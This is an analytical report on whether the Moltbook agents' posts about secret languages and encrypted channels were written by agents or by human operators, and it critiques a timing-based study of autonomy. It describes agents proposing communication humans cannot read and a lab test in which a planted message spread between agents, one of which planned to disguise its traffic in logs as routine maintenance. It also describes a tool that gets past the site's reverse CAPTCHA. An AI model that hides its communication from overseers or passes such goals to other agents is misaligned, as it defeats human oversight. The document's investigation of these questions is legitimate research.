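Nobody has established when the exposure began. Tech Newsday reports that O'Reilly told 404 Media he waited a day for a reply after contacting Schlicht, and that he discovered the full extent of the flaw during that time. He must therefore have found some problem by about 30 January. The cause was a missing set of rules, so the database may well have been open from the day the site launched, but this is an inference.

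| Post | In circulation by | Was the database open? | Known sign of an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for encrypted messaging | 31 January, probably the 30th | Probably | None; eudaemon_0 later said it had written the post |
| "Why do we communicate in English at all?" | 31 January, probably the 30th | Probably | None; the owner reportedly denied prompting it but did not report a break-in |
| Proposal for an agent-only language | 31 January, probably the 30th | Probably | None, but there is no original to examine |
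| Pablo's post on communication humans cannot read | 30 January or a Friday in February | Only if it dates from January | None |

Harlan Stewart examined all three viral screenshots on 31 January, before Moltbook made its first repair. A stranger might therefore have been able to write or alter the posts in them.

### Whether an intruder wrote or changed them

There is no published evidence that an intruder did either. The only two documented uses of the flaw to change something on Moltbook are the demonstrations by 404 Media and Wiz. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent social network Moltbook left millions of credentials publicly exposed* (2026) says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the exposed data before Moltbook secured it, but does not say who looked for any or how. Tech Newsday stresses that it is impossible to know how many recent posts came from agents and how many from people exploiting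 the flaw.

Slashdot raised the possibility that advertisers had found the security flaw before the researchers did, and attributed the question to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evidently Stewart. But his opening message, which ETV Bharat reproduces, does not mention the flaw.

The advertisers would not have needed to break into an account, because each could post through his own agent. ETV Bharat names the two agents that Stewart linked to marketers as ClawdJayesh and one promoting "Claude Connection", evidently ClaudeConnect. This removes most of the doubt about whether ClawdJayesh's owner was the second marketer. eudaemon_0's encryption post advertised its owner's app, so a stranger would have had little apparent reason to take over the agent to write it.

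What the agents and their owners did afterwards also makes it unlikely that an intruder wrote the posts. Eudaemon_0 claimed the encryption post as its own, and @wjayesh's agent reportedly explained its question. Once 404 Media had reported the flaw, either owner could have avoided embarrassment by blaming a hacker, but neither is known to have done so. This doesn't settle whether the owners or their agents chose the words.

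Someone might instead have altered a genuine post. Only one of the surviving copies of the encryption post contains the word "public". An intruder could have added it, but someone able to rewrite anything on Moltbook would have had little reason to make such a harmless change. The copies otherwise agree closely in the passages the press quoted.

The proposal for an agent-only language is harder to assess because Stewart could not find it on the site. Someone might have posted it with a stolen key, and the account's owner or Moltbook might then have removed it. But a faked screenshot would explain the missing post equally well, and faking one takes less effort than breaking into an account.

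### Repairs and the lobster puzzle

Closing the database did not disable any keys that people had already copied, so Moltbook also had to replace them. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that this would be difficult because new keys would lock every agent out, and Moltbook could send replacements only if it had a way to contact the owners. Schlicht had stopped answering him, and he assumed that the old keys still worked. BeyondMachines advised owners to change their keys "if that feature becomes available". Other accounts say that Moltbook reset every key while the site was offline at the start of February. The old keys had probably stopped working by the time the site returned, since O'Reilly was only assuming otherwise and may have spoken before the reset.

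The reset did nothing to stop people from posting through their own accounts. Later in February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to let programs through and stop people. The poster is given an arithmetic problem about lobsters, with the words broken up by stray punctuation and random capital letters, and has to answer within a time limit. A language model can usually read the garbled text and answer faster than a person can.

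A person who has written a post themselves can get past the test by having a program send the puzzle to a language model and return the model's answer. A ready-made package called *moltbook-verify*, listed on PyPI, a public directory of Python software, solves the puzzles automatically.

The developer of that package argues that the test admits the people it was meant to stop and excludes some real agents. He says that any person can read through the garbling and do the sum in seconds, while small language models running on an owner's computer often fail. He also claims that most OpenClaw agents use such small models, but this is doubtful, since The Economist reported that Claude 4.5, a large commercial model, was the most popular choice.

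Even a puzzle that no person could solve would not show who wrote a post, because an agent could solve it and then publish text its operator dictated.

### Checking provenance now

Moltbook was still using the puzzle in autumn 2026, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. To claim an agent, an owner now has to confirm an email address as well as post a code on X. On 1 October, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, and 214,000 of them (7.3%) had a verified link to a person, compared with the roughly 1% that O'Reilly reported in February. The link still identifies only the owner of the account.

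The magazine Exame examined 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments for signs of how they were produced. Three accounts posted at very regular intervals of about three minutes, although Moltbook's public limit was one post every 30 minutes. That strongly suggests automatic scheduling, but a person could still have written the text. Exame also found 651 comments that appeared to include leaked instructions or drafts, some beginning with a remark that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. These are better evidence that a model produced the text, but they do not show who wrote the instructions, or whether the instructions were for that comment or for every comment the agent made.

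A reader therefore still cannot tell from the site alone whether a person or an agent wrote a given post. Fortune reported that Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, said the same of the January site. The puzzle came too late to help with the private-channel posts. If Moltbook kept records of the requests it received in January, they might show whether the encryption post came from the same computer as eudaemon_0's other posts, which would help rule out a stranger as the author. They would not show whether the agent wrote the post or an operator typed it on that computer.

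## Whether the talk of secrecy continued without human operators

Moltbook did not show who had written a post, so Li used posting times to estimate which agents people were steering. He also had an unplanned test when Moltbook went offline at the start of February and reset every agent's key before reopening. If people were behind a theme, it should have become rarer while they were still reconnecting their agents. Talk of a secret language did become rarer, but by much less than open hostility to humans, and Li did not attribute the talk to people.

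### Regular and irregular posters

Li's method relies on the heartbeat, the scheduled wake-up at which an agent checks Moltbook. An agent that posts only on schedule should leave fairly even gaps between posts, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li measured how even the gaps were with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average.

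Suppose an agent makes five posts, with gaps of 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.2 hours between them. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.16 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.04. A second agent leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 15.4 hours. Its average gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 6.6 hours and its CoV about 1.65. The first agent seems to be running on a timer. The second made four posts in just over half an hour and then none for 15 hours, as might happen if its operator played with it one evening and came back the next day.

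Li's data covered 14 days and included 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents. He calculated a CoV only for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. He left out comments because an agent may comment whenever another user mentions it.

| CoV | Li's category | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
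| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. By that standard, 15.3% of these authors were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li says he cannot tell whether the human influence was manipulation, harmless testing, ordinary collaboration or artistic performance.

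### Secret languages and five other themes

Li then searched by keyword for six themes that had drawn attention to the site. For each theme, he checked the CoV of the first author to use one of the keywords and compared the theme's share of posts before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Share before | Share after | Fall | First author | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.22-fold | Mixed timing | Probably human |
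| "My human" | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.93-fold | Not classifiable | Suggested by the site |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.88-fold | Irregular | Probably human |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.53-fold | Irregular | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Not given | Not given | 2.48-fold | Irregular | Probably human |
| Secret language | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.55-fold | Not classifiable | Mixed |

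Li classed a theme as probably human if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share fell more than twofold. He classed it as suggested by the site if it matched a topic in SKILL.md, the site's instruction file for agents, and as mixed otherwise. Secret-language talk was classed as mixed because its first author had posted too little to have a CoV and its share fell only 1.55-fold. "Mixed" here means that both tests were inconclusive, not that people and agents both contributed. His scheme had no category for themes that agents had started by themselves.

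Li concludes in his summary that the viral narratives about Moltbook were "overwhelmingly human-driven". He lists a private language among the things that made the site famous, but his conclusion does not cover the talk of secret languages. He leans slightly toward the view that this talk survived partly through the agents' own interaction, because they tend to discuss what AI can do whether or not people intervene.

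Li emphasizes that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six authors who started the themes had a CoV, and only about 15% of all authors with a CoV were clearly autonomous. Four authors picked at random from everyone with a CoV would include no clearly autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

A large fall in a theme is also weak evidence that people were behind it. The phrase "my human" had the second-largest fall in the table, but Li attributes the phrase to SKILL.md and its fall to a temporary disruption to the site's suggestions. By his account, then, a theme could shrink sharply for reasons unrelated to operators.

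### When the fall happened

Li published an earlier version of the paper on 7 February, five days before the one described above. It covers posts up to 5 February, two days after the site reopened. Li found that secret-language talk was very slightly more common in those two days than before the shutdown, with the earlier share 0.96 times the later one. Hostility to humans had already fallen threefold.

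The two versions together show roughly when the share later fell. The share before the shutdown was probably 0.75% in both, because the earlier shares for other themes match. If so, secret-language talk made up about 0.78% of posts in the first two days after the restart. Including the next five days lowered the share to 0.48%. The key reset is a poor explanation for this decline, because operators were locked out on 3 February and had more time to reconnect each day.

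An influx of posts on other subjects fits the drop better. Li's collection grew from 91,792 posts in the first version to 226,938 in the second, and any theme that grew more slowly would shrink as a share of the total. "My human" fell from 7.0% of posts after the restart in the first version to 4.4% in the second, a drop of 37%. The estimated drop for secret-language talk is 38%. Dilution would reduce the shares of unrelated themes by similar proportions, as happened here. The number of posts about secret languages may have risen.

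### Which posts the keywords caught

Li searched for "secret language", "hidden language", "AI-to-AI", "code between", "communicate in" and "communicating in", but not "encrypt" or "private". The search might therefore miss a plea for encrypted messaging, and it would match a post about two agents communicating in French or an advertisement for AI-to-AI payments.

Among the posts that caused the alarm, "Why do we communicate in English at all?" contains a matching phrase. The surviving wording of the proposal for an agent-only language does not, and neither do the known lines of eudaemon_0's encryption post or Pablo's post about communication that humans could not read. The full text of any of these three might contain one. Li's figures may therefore describe a largely different set of posts from the ones that worried people.

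The comparison with anti-human posts has the same weakness. The keywords for that theme included "humans are", so eudaemon_0's conciliatory post "The humans are screenshotting us" would count as hostile to humans. Li does not report hand-checking a sample of matches for either theme.

### Marketers as another explanation

Even if the talk of secret languages survived the restart, human operators may have helped keep it going. Li found that promotional posts rose from 20.1% of all posts before the shutdown to 28.0% in the first days after it, and concluded that people with something to sell had reconnected their agents fastest. The encryption post advertised its operator's app, and Harlan Stewart had linked a second viral post to the marketer of a messaging product. Developers of such products had good reason to return their agents to a forum full of potential users.

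Commercial interest could therefore explain why secret-language talk held steady at first while hostility to humans, which has little commercial value, collapsed. This is an inference, because Li does not say how many of the secret-language posts were promotional. The cryptocurrency theme is evidence against it, since that theme had obvious commercial backers and still fell 2.48-fold. A researcher could test the idea by removing every account connected with a messaging product and checking whether the remaining secret-language talk fell as sharply as the other themes.

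### What the shutdown did to scheduled agents

A proper test would have cut off the operators and left the agents running, but the shutdown stopped both. Every agent needed a new key, even those that had been posting on their heartbeats for days without any attention, so an operator had to notice the problem and reconnect each one. The agents that came back soonest were probably those whose operators were paying the most attention, regardless of whether the operator or the agent had been choosing the words.

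Li gives two accounts of the restart that are hard to reconcile. In one, human-influenced agents returned first: 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. He regards this as the main confirmation of his method. But he also reports that autonomous agents rose from 9.2% of active authors before the shutdown to 47.9% from 3 to 6 February, because scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. He says elsewhere that all agents had to authenticate again. The 36.9% figure is also out of date. It comes from the first version of the paper, in which Li classified authors with as few as three posts. The second version gives 54.8%.

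The outage may explain part of the conflict, because it left a long gap in the record of every agent that posted both before and after it. An agent that posted every four hours, with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap across the outage, would have a CoV of about 1.44. It would count as human-influenced under Li's cut-offs, although it never missed a scheduled post while the site was up. The same would be true of any four-hourly agent that posted on both sides of the outage during his two weeks. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the outage. If he left it in, agents that returned promptly would tend to look irregular for that reason alone. The 47.9% comes from a separate calculation over three-day windows, and a window that began after the restart would not include the outage gap.

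The length of the outage is also uncertain. Li says it lasted about 44 hours, but the times he gives, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February would fit both the 44 hours and Wiz's log, which shows that the firm could still alter a live post after 23:29 on 31 January. But the outage would then include all of 2 February, when Li counts 101 comments from four accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days, also reports a spike in activity on 2 February.

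The start date affects the result because Li counted only posts made before 17:35 on 31 January as earlier ones. If the site stayed up for another day, his comparison leaves out a day of posts from the height of public excitement, which might have changed the 0.75%.

The population of agents also changed. Of the 629 authors that Li first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of his study, while tens of thousands of new agents arrived. The shares before and after the shutdown therefore come largely from different agents, and cannot show whether an agent that had talked about secrecy kept doing so.

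### How much timing reveals about people

An agent can post irregularly without human help because it does not have to post at every heartbeat. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability *q* each time, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups would have a CoV of about 0.71, in Li's middle band. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them. The test would therefore not count an agent as autonomous if it often chose not to post, even though it made that choice itself.

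Moltbook's instructions may have added to the irregularity. The copy that Simon Willison made on 30 January told agents to check the site every four hours, while the version that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote told them to check every 30 minutes. An agent that followed the first and then the second would have left long gaps and then short ones. It isn't clear whether the instructions changed during Li's two weeks.

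Zerhoudi and colleagues also read irregular timing in nearly the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 had a CoV well above 0.7. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They attributed these bursts, separated by long pauses, to automated scripts, because no person could type that fast. Their measure combined posts with comments, so it is not directly comparable with Li's. A person may also have written and started such a script, in which case both readings would be partly right, but neither shows who chose the words.

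Regular timing is just as ambiguous, since a program can post a person's words on a schedule. Li found a group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint", apparently a token-minting scheme, in which 64% came from accounts that his method classified as autonomous. Those accounts may only have been running a minting command on a timer.

No operators had told Li which posts they ordered, so he could not measure how often his method was wrong. Instead, he checked whether other signs of human involvement agreed with the timing of posts. In the first version of the paper, he reported that they did. Among very regular authors, 18.3% belonged to an X account with no followers, compared with 28.5% of very irregular ones, and promotional language was also more common among irregular authors. Both relationships disappeared in the second version, which used more data and a higher minimum number of posts. Li now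 says the signals measure different things, so the method's main support is the evidence from the restart, despite its problems.

The method's five-post minimum excludes 82% of authors, including the first to mention a secret language. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that the median account's first and last recorded actions, in a sample from the first 12 days, were only 2.48 minutes apart, which is too short a time to measure a daily rhythm.

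The time of day when agents posted is another possible clue. Brach and colleagues cite a study that found activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours and concluded that people often triggered the posts. The peak could also have occurred without people triggering posts, because many agents ran on their operators' own computers, which people tend to switch off at night, and operators could restrict heartbeats to certain hours.

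### Whether agents passed the idea on

Agents could have kept the talk of secrecy alive by repeating one another. The most direct search for this kind of spread is in an appendix to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026). The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent that adopts it to pass it on to others.

The researchers started with about 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before 18 March and removed a spam campaign for a token, which halved the number. A keyword search for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul" left about 35,000 candidates. They then used a Claude model to classify which of these were real attempts to spread a message from agent to agent, and kept about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. Finally, they looked for other posts that shared links, unusual names, ten-word sequences or general meaning with these posts.

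Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread messages from agent to agent, but probably none succeeded. In each group of similar posts, one or a few accounts had written most of the messages, and the others stopped soon after those accounts did. The clearest case was a request to post in the community m/askmoltys and to copy the whole invitation into every future post. Seven accounts posting at matching rates produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the instructions, but no more agents seem to have picked them up from those few. Crustafarianism was a partial exception because some posts continued after its main promoter slowed down, though human operators who had heard of the religion may have been responsible.

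The appendix reports a search for messages that asked readers to spread them, which the known private-channel posts did not do. eudaemon_0 asked who was interested in encrypted messaging, and another agent could have taken up the subject without copying any of the post's text. The search therefore does not rule out that talk of secrecy spread by example. It does make it less likely that agents persuaded one another in a chain, because even posts that explicitly told readers to pass them on got no further than their first readers.

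In laboratory tests, the same researchers did get ideas to spread. They gave a message about AI supremacy to one member of a six-agent programming team and let it write to the others. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted the message, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. One agent that adopted it wrote in its memory file that the group's traffic would appear in the logs as "Routine System-Level Maintenance". An interest in concealment can evidently pass between agents under some conditions, but here the researchers had planted the original message, after using another model to refine such messages until they spread well.

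Other studies of Moltbook found little of the back-and-forth that would help an idea spread. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, when the private-channel posts were new. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1% of messages. Among the rest, only 0.2% of sampled pairs shared more than half their combined vocabulary. Agents, or the people running them, copied whole messages much more often than they reworked them. This is only indirect evidence about the talk of secrecy, since two agents can make the same proposal in different words.

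Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. That is odd behaviour for an agent seeking partners for a private channel. Agents might have continued the discussion by direct message, but the public record contains little sign that they followed up on their proposals.

### Data that would settle the question

The Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies manipulation on social media, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. Li reports that it found the line between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts in several ways that the site's design did not prevent. Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, and he proposes his timing method as a way to address it. Price and colleagues agree with the institute, saying that public traces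 alone cannot resolve the balance between human prompting and agent autonomy. Li's own result supports them in the case of the posts about secrecy, since his method could not determine where the theme began.

Researchers could still learn more from the 232,000 posts that Brach and colleagues have released, which cover the first 12 days and include times and authors' names. They could search the posts for encryption, private messaging and secret languages, read the matches, and set aside advertisements and jokes. They could then follow the same agents from before the outage to after it, calculating their CoV separately for each period. If the agents that had discussed private channels earlier returned to the subject, and had no product to promote, the case for a lasting interest would be stronger, although their operators might still have told them to do it.

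Ruling out involvement by the operators requires the same private records that could show who wrote the encryption post. If a few hundred operators volunteered their agents' session transcripts, SOUL.md and memory files, researchers could check Li's classifications against known cases. Volunteers might not be typical, and operators with something to hide would be unlikely to come forward.

A cleaner test would be an experiment in which researchers set up agents with OpenClaw's default files, send them to Moltbook, and leave half of them alone for two weeks with their heartbeats running. Operators would talk to the other half as usual but never mention privacy. If the agents left alone asked for private channels about as often as the others, the talk would not depend on day-to-day human involvement. If they never asked, that would count against the idea that agents raise the subject unprompted,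 at least for the models in the trial. Running the experiment now would not recreate the conditions of January 2026, because newer models may behave differently and their training data may include accounts of the Moltbook scare.
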